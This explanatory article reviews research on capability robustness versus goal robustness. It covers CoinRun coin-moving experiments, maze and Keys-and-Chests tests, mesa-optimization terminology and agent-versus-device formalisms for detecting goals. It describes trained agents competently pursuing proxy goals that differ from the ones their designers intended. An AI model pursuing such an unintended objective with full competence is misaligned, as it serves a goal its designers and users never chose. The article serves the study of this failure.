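# Capability robustness and goal robustness: can a trained agent's competence be told apart from its objective when conditions change?

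## What is the difference between losing a capability and losing a goal?

Capability robustness is the degree to which an AI agent that learns by trial and error stays competent, at whatever it is doing, when conditions differ from those of its training. Goal robustness is the degree to which the agent keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended under those conditions. AI safety researchers have treated the two separately since about 2019, because an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

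The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent usually ran past it and continued skilfully to the right-hand end. An agent that fell into the first pit of the altered level would also miss the coin, but because it had stopped playing competently. The trained agent was still playing well when it arrived at the wrong place.

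### Reward, policy and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains agents like these using a numerical score called the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels of the screen), picks an action, such as running or jumping, and then receives a reward. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that the agent collects more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. The designers write the reward function to try to give the agent the goal they intend. In CoinRun, they reward the agent for reaching the coin.

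However, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training is over, an agent's actions no longer depend on the reward function that shaped it. A CoinRun agent in a new level does whatever its parameters make it do, and no reward corrects it.

The behaviour those parameters produce depends on the training distribution, which is the range of situations that can come up in training and how often each does. A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the agent meets many different layouts and cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin is at the right. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. Moving the coin is one example, and changing the contrast of the picture is another. *Goal Misgeneralization in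 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of the CoinRun study by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, uses the contrast change as its example of a capability failure in the same game.

Let R be a reward function for reaching the coin, and R′ one for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, R and R′ give reward together, so a policy that scores well on R also scores well on R′, and the training score can't distinguish them. R′ is then a proxy goal, meaning one that earns high reward in training only because it coincides with the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a network's parameters. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which setting a training run produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial parameter values, and partly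 on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Telling the two goals apart requires a distinguishing level, a test environment in which they call for different behaviour.

The same agent can lose either its capability or its goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to find that order by following an expert partner around a three-dimensional world. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and got round the obstacles without difficulty. The training was the same in both tests, so it makes little sense to call an agent's capability or goal robust without naming the change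 it has to withstand.

### Two axes instead of one number

Researchers usually measure robustness as a single number, the average reward an agent earns on the training distribution minus the average it earns after the shift. In CoinRun, this number cannot distinguish the agent in the pit from the agent at the wall. If each earned 10 points a level in training and now earns nothing, the drop is 10 for both.

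*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes two ways for a trained agent to score badly in a new situation. The agent may fail to generalize in any way and break, or it may competently achieve an objective that differs from the one it was trained on. Mikulik therefore proposed describing robustness along two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment, and observed that failures look different depending on where an agent falls on these axes.

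The second axis changes what counts as an improvement. On a single scale, an agent that holds up better under a shift is the better agent. On two axes, robust capabilities are good only insofar as a robust goal matches them, and for some systems Mikulik would rather see total confusion in a new situation than competence in the service of the wrong objective. (Behind this preference lies the claim that misdirected competence can do more damage than incompetence.)

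Mikulik acknowledged that the single number has a clear definition, whereas the two-dimensional picture did not yet have "an obvious way to ground its two axes in measurable quantities". Mikulik recommended the picture as an intuition.

To place an agent on the capability axis, one has to decide what it is supposed to be competent at. If that is still only the training task after the shift, the agent at the right-hand wall counts as incompetent too. Competence therefore has to be judged against whatever the agent is now trying to do, which requires knowing its position on the goal axis.

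In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, a reader who signs as William_S suggested a way to measure competence that relies less on human judgment. An evaluator first infers, from the agent's behaviour after the shift, which reward function it seems to be maximizing. The evaluator then trains a fresh system on that reward function until it does equally well, and counts the training steps. Matching an agent that clears a whole level of enemies would take far more steps than matching one that is stuck in a corner. The method's weak point is the inference, because if the evaluator picks the wrong reward function, the count measures skill at something the agent was never doing.

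### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

The idea behind the two axes already appears in the 2019 paper, where Hubinger and colleagues warn of a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They illustrate it with an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door is the same as reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate reliably to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects.

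*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) named the axes a year later. It defined them using an agent's behavioural objective, the reward function that its observed behaviour appears to optimize. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off the training distribution. It is objective robust if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is "impact aligned" with the objective it was trained under. The optimal policy is what the agent would do if it never made a mistake. An agent is impact aligned with people if it takes no actions that they would judge bad or dangerous, and this definition replaces people's judgment with the training objective.

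These definitions give the desired result for the CoinRun agent. The agent seems to be trying to reach the right-hand end, and it still gets there in the altered levels, so it is capability robust. It is not objective robust, because even a flawless version would run past the coin. In a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Rohin Shah, who was reviewing such work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, preferred to separate the two kinds of robustness less than Hubinger had. Shah expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds.

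Koch and colleagues adopted Hubinger's term in 2021 and reported what they describe as the first explicit demonstrations of "objective robustness failures". They had retitled the study by 2022, and in its acknowledgements they thank Shah, who had been sceptical in 2020, for proposing the term "goal misgeneralization". Shah also used the term in a paper with Varma and others that year.

Goal robustness, also called objective robustness, is a property that an agent has to some degree, whereas goal misgeneralization is a specific kind of failure. Its definition requires competence. Shah and colleagues exclude every case in which the model breaks, acts randomly or otherwise shows no competent capabilities. An agent that loses both its skill and its goal therefore has a capability failure.

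### A goal without an internal search

The meaning of "goal" changed along with the names. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training happens to produce a network that runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its search criterion the mesa-objective.

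A mesa-objective is a fact about a network's internal workings, while a behavioural objective is inferred from what the system does. The 2019 paper defines the behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, meaning an ideal version of the methods that work back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, including the bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. For any system, one can write down a function that assigns 1 to the actions the system takes and 0 to all others, which fits perfectly but is useless.

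An agent might therefore have an informative behavioural objective and no mesa-objective. Matthew Barnett argued this in two posts. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (Barnett, 2019) uses the example of a maze with keys and chests, where the reward comes from opening chests and going to the nearest key is a good way of getting it. A plain feedforward network, which passes its input through a stack of layers once and returns an action, could do this by following a wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards the key. The network would be applying a rule of thumb, though an onlooker would suppose that it was ranking plans by how many keys they yield.

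*Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020) gives the example of a lunar lander. Two flags define a landing pad, but during training the pad is also always red. The lander might end up with three rules that set the thrusters according to whether red ground lies to the left, to the right, or directly below. Given a blue pad and a red crater, this controller would steer competently to the crater.

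Barnett trained neither agent, so the examples show only that the combination is conceivable. Hubinger replied under the lander post that an agent with a list of such rules still fits the mesa-optimization framework, with an objective that switches from case to case. Hubinger also thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need real optimization, but was "pretty uncertain" about it. Barnett answered that one can make up an objective for any agent after the fact, and that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the agent's source code.

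Experimenters don't need to settle that dispute. In the discussion of Barnett's earlier post, a researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper conceded that mesa-optimization was too specific a concept for the practical worry. The researcher was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, and cared more about the claim that an agent's own goals, however they are described, generally differ from the reward.

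Koch and colleagues count a system as having a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does. They take this criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of looking at a system the intentional stance. The CoinRun study needs no stronger definition. The criterion rules out the bottle cap's objective, since "it does what it does" predicts nothing, but it leaves open whether the agent represents its objective explicitly. Shah and colleagues don't require an internal representation of a goal either. The moved-coin result therefore shows that "get to the end of the level" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin". The network may contain something like a stored target, or a bundle of habits such as running right and jumping over obstacles.

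In an exchange under *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Someone suggested an image classifier, but the reader asked why its objective was not simply to classify pandas accurately, in which case the objective had failed too. A better example was a robot that plans by search and does poorly in unfamiliar surroundings because the search cannot cope with the reward function its engineers wrote by hand. The engineers can read the robot's goal in the code, so they can attribute the failure to its capabilities. A trained policy has no line of code that states its goal, so its failures cannot be sorted this way. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a categorization with better grounding in theory may one day replace the distinction.

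Mikulik's missing measurements leave two questions. The first is how the experimenters measured which capabilities an agent retained after a shift, since its reward had collapsed and could not be evidence that they were intact. The second is whether competence and goal are separate in the trained policy itself, or only in an observer's description of it.

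## How was retained capability measured in the game experiments?

Langosco and colleagues inferred competence from where agents ended up, rather than scoring it directly. They trained agents in games where an easy cue always accompanied the reward, then separated the two at test time. An agent that still got past the enemies, or found its way through an unfamiliar maze, had evidently kept some of its skill. Estimates of how much it had kept depend on what the experimenters counted and on which levels, and in CoinRun they used two different sets of levels.

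### The training set-up

The games come from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade games in which a program generates the levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents' networks take in the current screen and have no memory of earlier ones, so an agent cannot recall a coin it has already run past.

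The agents trained on many levels so that they would develop general skills. Langosco and colleagues regard varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that had only memorised sequences of moves would have no general skill to retain. The agents first encountered the altered levels during testing, except in one CoinRun experiment that mixed some altered levels into training.

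### CoinRun: two counts on two sets of levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Any collision with an obstacle kills the character, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns points. For the test, they moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to a random spot that the character can reach.

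They reported how often two outcomes occurred. In a "failure of capability", the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent reaches the end without getting the coin. They measured failures of capability on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on the shifted levels, where the coin can be anywhere.

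The count of deaths therefore describes how well the agent plays under the conditions it trained in. Capability robustness concerns how well it plays after the shift, and for that one has to look at the other count. To arrive at the end of a shifted level, an agent has to clear the same sorts of pits and enemies as in training, so every episode in which it arrives without the coin is also an episode in which its skill survived. (A separate test, with an end wall that the character can pass through, favoured "move right" over "move to the wall" as the description of what the agent was doing.)

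In an episode on a shifted level, the agent can get the coin, reach the end without it, or do neither. Langosco and colleagues report only how often the agent reaches the end without the coin. If that happens in 30 levels out of 100, the agent could have got the coin in all of the other 70, died in all of them, or done some of each.

The shift should cause few extra deaths, because it moves one harmless object and leaves the terrain unchanged. Still, a trained network might react badly to a coin in the middle of the screen or to an end wall without one, and only a count of deaths on the shifted levels could rule that out. For *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, on the same number of levels and for the same number of steps. They show one shifted level in which monsters keep this agent on the left. This outcome, which the experiment did not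 count, therefore does occur, but a single level does not show how often.

### How often does an agent hit the coin by accident?

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin because the coin lies in its way. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a crude, untrained policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, and it got the coin this way in 55.50% of shifted levels. The trained agent, tested on 50,000 such levels, got it in 59.13%. They think the gap of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. When they watched the trained agent play, it ran past the coin, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

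The number of coins is a very poor measure of skill on shifted levels, since two hundred million steps of training raised it by less than four points.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, working out how often an agent would capture the coin if it were invisible. This gives the rate for a policy that ignores the coin. If a trained agent misses a visible coin as often as that policy would, the coin has no influence on its path. Even when every training level had the coin at the end, their agent's rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than it would be for a policy that ignores the coin. This suggests that the coin attracted the agent a little, although the rate would also fall if seeing a coin in an odd place made the agent die or get stuck more often, since those episodes don't count as goal misgeneralization.

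Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that does have a memory. They trained agents from ten random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial parameters), kept the best-scoring parameters from each run and tested them on 1,000 episodes. They reported average reward instead of counting outcomes. A coin was worth 10 points, so an average of 4 means the agent got the coin in 40% of levels. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they seem to have collected coins only by running into them by accident.

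The studies differ in algorithm, memory, coin placement and what they reported, so it is hard to say why one found a slight sensitivity to the coin and the other almost none. The difference matters little for assessing goal robustness, since both agents mostly ignored the coin. Neither comparison helps much in assessing capability robustness, because an agent that fell into the first pit of every level would also score the same, zero, whether the coin was visible or invisible.

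The baseline also affects what counts as a bad result. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward on the test levels but sets no threshold, and Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that performance below the optimum can still be beneficial, and they use the outcome when nobody deploys an agent as one reference value. In CoinRun that value is zero, so the misgeneralizing agent scores well above it, but it does barely better than an agent that cannot see the coin.

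### Moving the coin in a few training levels

In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, made goal misgeneralization on the shifted levels much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further.

This suggests that the original agents' problem was their goal. The extra levels contain the same terrain and enemies as the others, so such a small number of them would be unlikely to fix a serious lack of skill. However, the measure is again how often the agent reaches the end without the coin, which could fall because the agent gets the coin more often or because it dies more often.

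Shah and colleagues' version of the experiment does not have this problem, because average reward can rise only if the agent gets more coins. They trained agents on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% and tested them with the coin anywhere in the level. The agents collected it reliably, even in parts of the level where they had never seen a coin. They must still have been able to run and jump well after the shift, so the result is evidence about both capability robustness and goal robustness. However, it applies only to the retrained agents, and those trained with the coin always at the end might have been less skilled to begin with.

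### Mazes: a corner, a colour and a shape

In the first maze experiment, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at a random spot, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Retained skill is easier to recognise here than in CoinRun, because an agent can get through a good part of many CoinRun levels just by pressing "right", while a mouse that only pressed "up" and "right" would soon reach a dead end. The agent also cannot have memorised the route, because each maze is new to it.

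Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, from size 1 (the corner itself) to size 16. Scores on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as its cue until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising. Once the cheese can lie a few squares from the corner, going to the corner no longer always earns the training reward, so training could have corrected the habit.

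The second maze experiment removes location as a cue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding occasions when it had to pass through the red line to get there, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. The training object was both yellow and a line, and the reward did not distinguish between these features, so whether the agent misgeneralized depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines.

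The 89% is an incomplete measure of capability because Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but don't say how often. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how often agents failed in a similar experiment. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Reaching neither object is the equivalent of dying or getting stuck in CoinRun, and they counted it on the same levels they used to measure the choice of goal.

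Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) offers an explanation for the original preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the object through one of the image's three colour channels (red, green or blue), and which channel they used was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference.

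The 89% is therefore best taken as describing only the agents in that experiment. The experiment's evidence about capability depends less on the seed, because crossing a maze to a red line takes the same navigation as crossing it to a yellow gem. An agent can be equally competent whichever one its seed leads it to prefer.

### Keys and Chests: a goal or a clumsy habit?

Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's proposed maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. In training there are twice as many chests as keys. The test reverses this ratio, so half the keys are useless.

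The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned a simple objective, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The detours support this reading over poor planning in unfamiliar conditions, because the agent needed skill to reach each surplus key and every detour went towards keys. An agent that was merely bad at planning would also make detours that led to nothing in particular. The agent may have acquired this preference because keys are scarce in training. Nearly every key then leads to a chest, so collecting keys earns a high reward, and the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

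The case is weaker than the one for CoinRun, because surplus keys only delay the opening of a chest, unless time runs out. Training multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999 for every step of delay, so a chest opened 100 steps late still has 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of its value. Limited skill could easily produce an inefficiency of that size. Langosco and colleagues also say the behaviour happens "routinely" but give no frequency. They plot the average return (the total reward from an episode), which is much lower with many keys than in training. But the number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, so the highest possible return may differ between the two environments.

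Failures can be hard to classify. The game displays the keys that the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures of keys while a chest remained unopened. This is a navigation failure, because the inventory display can't be picked up. In a tally like the one for CoinRun, it would have counted as "gets stuck", even though the behavior makes sense only if the agent is after keys.

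### Scoring agents by the proxy goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built grid-world versions of the two mazes and of Keys and Chests to compare training methods. Some of their agents scored badly on distinguishing levels. To call that goal misgeneralization, they had to show that the agents were still competent, so they made two measurements.

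They first measured return on non-distinguishing levels, which they define as levels where every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner is an example. In both cheese environments, every agent achieved high return on these levels, whatever mixture of levels it had trained on. Like the count of deaths on CoinRun's training levels, this measure shows only that the agent can play when the goals coincide.

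They then measured proxy return on distinguishing levels, using a second reward function that was never used in training. In the corner environment, it gives one point the first time the mouse reaches the corner. In the environment that replaces the coloured objects with cheese and a dish, it gives a point for reaching the dish. The trends in proxy return were opposite to those in true return, with agents that got little cheese on these levels scoring well on the proxy. An agent that could no longer navigate would have scored badly on both. Counting arrivals at the end of CoinRun's shifted levels also tests competence on the levels where the reward collapsed, because reaching the end is the proxy goal there.

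Keys and Chests has no such clean proxy reward, because an agent that collects keys also opens chests, so the experimenters reported the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting too many. The check on non-distinguishing levels was also useful here, because it showed that agents trained only on levels with many keys did poorly on levels with few keys, which they had never seen. A preference for keys does little harm on those levels, so it could not explain the low scores.

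No policy can score on every level, because the walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. The program that builds these mazes puts a wall on each square with a probability of 25%. This makes the cheese unreachable in around 18% of levels where it is in the corner and around 7% of levels where it can be anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore took the return of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the highest return one could expect.

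Their results also show that the threshold varies between environments and is not always the 2% found in CoinRun. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough, but that figure depends on how the dish is represented in the observation. The experimenters had included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish the easier cue. When they included the dish's position only once, agents were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. As with the colour channels, the choice of goal depended on a detail of the input unrelated to how hard the maze is to navigate.

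Widening the region around the corner helped less in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment than in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed levels where the cheese was somewhere in the region with levels where it was exactly in the corner, and agents given ordinary training got low returns for every size of region. The two results are compatible because in the earlier experiment the cheese could be anywhere in the region in every training level, so the agent saw far more levels with the cheese outside the corner.

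### What a full set of counts would show

Suppose four CoinRun agents each play 100 ordinary levels, and each dies or gets stuck in 5. They then play 100 shifted levels, and afterwards the same levels with the coin invisible. The figures in the table are invented.

| Agent | Gets the coin | Misses the coin, reaches the end | Dies or gets stuck | Gets the coin when it is invisible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
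| A | 90 | 5 | 5 | 40 | Capability and goal both robust |
| B | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40 | Goal misgeneralization |
| C | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40 | Capability failure |
| D | 60 | 35 | 5 | 40 | Capability robust, goal partly robust |

Average reward cannot distinguish B from C, because both average 4 points a level and collect the same number of coins whether or not they can see them. They differ in the other 60 levels, where B reaches the end 55 times and C reaches it 5 times. Scoring them by the proxy goal, reaching the end, would show this difference.

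Agents A and C have the same results on the two counts that Langosco and colleagues reported. Each dies or gets stuck in 5 of 100 ordinary levels and reaches the end without the coin in 5 of 100 shifted levels. Yet A is the best agent in the table and C is the worst. Telling them apart requires counting either the coins collected or the deaths on the shifted levels.

The agent in Langosco and colleagues' study missed the coin less often than a policy unaffected by it would, and D is an exaggerated version of that agent. D plays as well as B and gets 20 more coins than would be expected by accident. The coin therefore has some influence on where D goes, and "the end of the level" doesn't fully describe its goal.

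The verdict on C is uncertain because it assumes that an agent could only be aiming for the coin or the right-hand end. Suppose that in 50 of its 55 failures, C had climbed to the highest platform in the level and stayed there. The row would contain the same numbers, but "gets stuck" would be the wrong description of an agent that reliably finds the highest platform. Proxy return would not reveal this either, unless someone had written a reward function for height. Langosco and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a formal definition that weighs an agent's behaviour against a range of possible goals.

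## How can behaviour be tested for having a goal at all?

Langosco and colleagues' definition compares two explanations of the path an agent took, without requiring anyone to guess the agent's goal beforehand. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal from a long list and made occasional mistakes. The second is that it was following a fixed rule that turns each input into an output, with no goal involved. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

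### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two ways of describing a system. Describing it as an agent means stating what it optimizes, while describing it as a device means stating directly how its outputs depend on its inputs. Any system can be described both ways, but one description is usually simpler. For a falling stone, Newton's laws do better, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. For a thermostat, "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo merely reacts to the board when it runs without search, but "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

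To apply the method, an observer lists possible devices and possible goals, and gives each entry a prior weight. The observer then works out how probable the recorded actions would be under each entry, and takes a weighted average over the devices and another over the goals. These averages are called mixtures. If the observer starts with even odds that the system is a device or an agent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is an agent as the goal mixture divided by the sum of the two mixtures.

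Orseau and colleagues assume that each candidate agent errs a certain fraction of the time and otherwise picks an optimal action. That fraction is unknown in advance, so they average over all values from 0 to 1.

They tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, steering a triangle around it themselves. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices were lookup tables that choose a move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. Scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. Running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, while going straight to the magenta balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, scored 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent, so the method can recognise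 a goal even when a system pursues it rather badly.

### The definition of goal misgeneralization

The comparison entered the CoinRun study late. David Krueger, who joined after the first preprint, proposed using it, and Orseau himself ran the test described below. Write τ for a trajectory (the record of an agent's states and actions), R for a reward function and d for a device, and let η stand for the prior weights. Langosco and colleagues define the agent mixture and the device mixture as

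p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the shifted environment. The first condition rules out policies that succeed, and the second is meant to rule out those that no longer act competently.

The same ingredients yield a posterior over goals, which ranks the candidates by how well they fit:

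η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Calculating p_dev(τ | d) is simple because it only requires running the device. Calculating p_agt(τ | R) requires a model of how an agent with goal R behaves, including its mistakes. One option is to let a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward. Another is to train a network on R and measure how often it produces τ. The second option would come closest to what an experimenter wants to know, but Langosco and colleagues consider it intractable. They used a model with an unknown error rate, like the one from 2018.

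Suppose an agent makes ten moves, and each is the only optimal one among four actions for reaching a certain square. Let e be the fraction of the time that it picks an action at random. A random pick is right a quarter of the time, so the probability of the optimal move is 1 − 3e/4 at each step. Averaging over all error rates gives

∫₀¹ (1 − 3e/4)¹⁰ de ≈ 0.12

Ten random moves would match this path with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. (Orseau and colleagues count only a wrong action as an error, which changes 0.12 to 1/11, or 0.09.)

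The figure of 0.12 applies only if the observer knew which square to consider. On a 20-by-20 grid with no favoured target, each of about 400 squares has a prior weight of 1/400, so the right square contributes only 0.0003, which is still about 320 times the probability under random moves. The prior matters more on shorter paths, and at least six optimal moves are needed to overcome it.

### The gridworld test

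Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. They generated four types of path, all from random starting points:

- In distribution, the path is the shortest route to a fixed square, which is also the intended goal.
- In goal misgeneralization, the intended goal has moved to a random square, but the path is still the shortest route to the old one.
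- In capability failure, the path consists of random moves for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the old route from the usual start to the usual goal. It then follows that route. This imitates a policy that has memorised a single route.
- In the robust case, the goal has moved and the path is the shortest route to its new position.

| Type of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
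|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts all four correctly. The agent mixture makes the misgeneralizing path about eight million times as probable as the device mixture does, a gap of 15.9 in log probability. The gap is much smaller for the capability failure. The device mixture scores 69 on it, which is the negative log probability of fifty random choices among four moves (50 × ln 4), and the agent mixture scores slightly worse. "Not an agent" here means that neither the list of devices nor the list of goals contained a good explanation.

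Scripts, not trained networks, produced all of these trajectories. Langosco and colleagues wrote the misgeneralizing script to match what they had seen their maze agents do. The test shows that the formula can tell perfect shortest paths from mostly random wandering, which is an easy case. Trained networks are messier, and nobody knows how the formula would score the paths of the maze agent that occasionally got stuck in a corner.

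They also never computed the definition for CoinRun, which would have required finding the optimal action at every moment for every candidate goal in a game with moving enemies. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The CoinRun result rests on counts of where agents ended up and a plausible guess at the proxy goal.

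*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small gridworlds. It proposes a ratio that needs no list of devices. The numerator is the probability of getting a given policy by drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of drawing that policy at random. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In randomly generated problems with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy's actions left the agent in the same state. Such a classifier is easier to compute, but an agent with a clear goal and poor skills would get a low score because the numerator includes only near-optimal policies.

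### What may a device observe?

The verdicts in the gridworld depend on the devices' input, which was only the type of the cell ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). A device that only links each type of cell to a move cannot steer towards a particular square from anywhere on the grid, so the shortest paths were bound to look purposeful by comparison.

Even these crude devices explain some competent behaviour very well. Suppose the ten optimal moves all go right along an open row, so the cell ahead is always empty. A quarter of the possible tables map an empty cell to a move right, so the device mixture gives the path a probability of about 0.12/4, or 0.03. That is a hundred times the 0.0003 for the goal. Squares further along the row also fit the path, but counting them raises the goal figure only about tenfold, so an agent heading straight for its target would still count as a device.

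Now suppose the route takes five moves right and five moves up, and the way ahead is open at every step, including the turn. No single response to "empty" predicts both directions, so the device mixture's probability falls to about one in a million. The agent is equally competent on both routes, but it can be identified as an agent only on the route with a turn.

A device that could also see its position would be a table with one move for each of the 400 squares. One such table leads from any square to the old goal by the shortest route, and it is identical to the scripted misgeneralizing policy. This table predicts every move as well as the goal does, so no observation of the policy on this grid could favour the goal over the table.

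Yet the device mixture as a whole would give short paths a very low probability. A shortest path never visits the same square twice, so each move depends on a new table entry, and only a quarter of the tables have the right entry for that move. If every table has equal weight, the mixture gives ten such moves a probability of exactly 4⁻¹⁰. The mixture includes the perfect table, but gives it a prior weight of only 1 in 4⁴⁰⁰.

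| Explanation of ten optimal moves | All in a straight line | Five right and five up |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for a square named in advance | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Heading for that square, as one of 400 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Device that sees the type of cell ahead | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| Device that sees its position | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Random moves | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The goal's advantage over position-reading devices therefore comes from the prior, because naming a destination takes much less information than listing a move for every square. The definition also scores each trajectory separately. If an observer pooled thousands of trajectories into one record, the same squares would keep recurring, and the device mixture would eventually predict new moves as well as the goal does. From then on, the goal would keep its existing lead but not add to it.

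A different prior could shrink that lead. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each device a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program. A short program can calculate the best route to a given square, so every agent also has a short description as a device. They point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length, that of an interpreter for agents. If the prior also penalizes devices for computing time, everything may instead look like an agent. They suggest compensating by lowering the prior weights of the goals.

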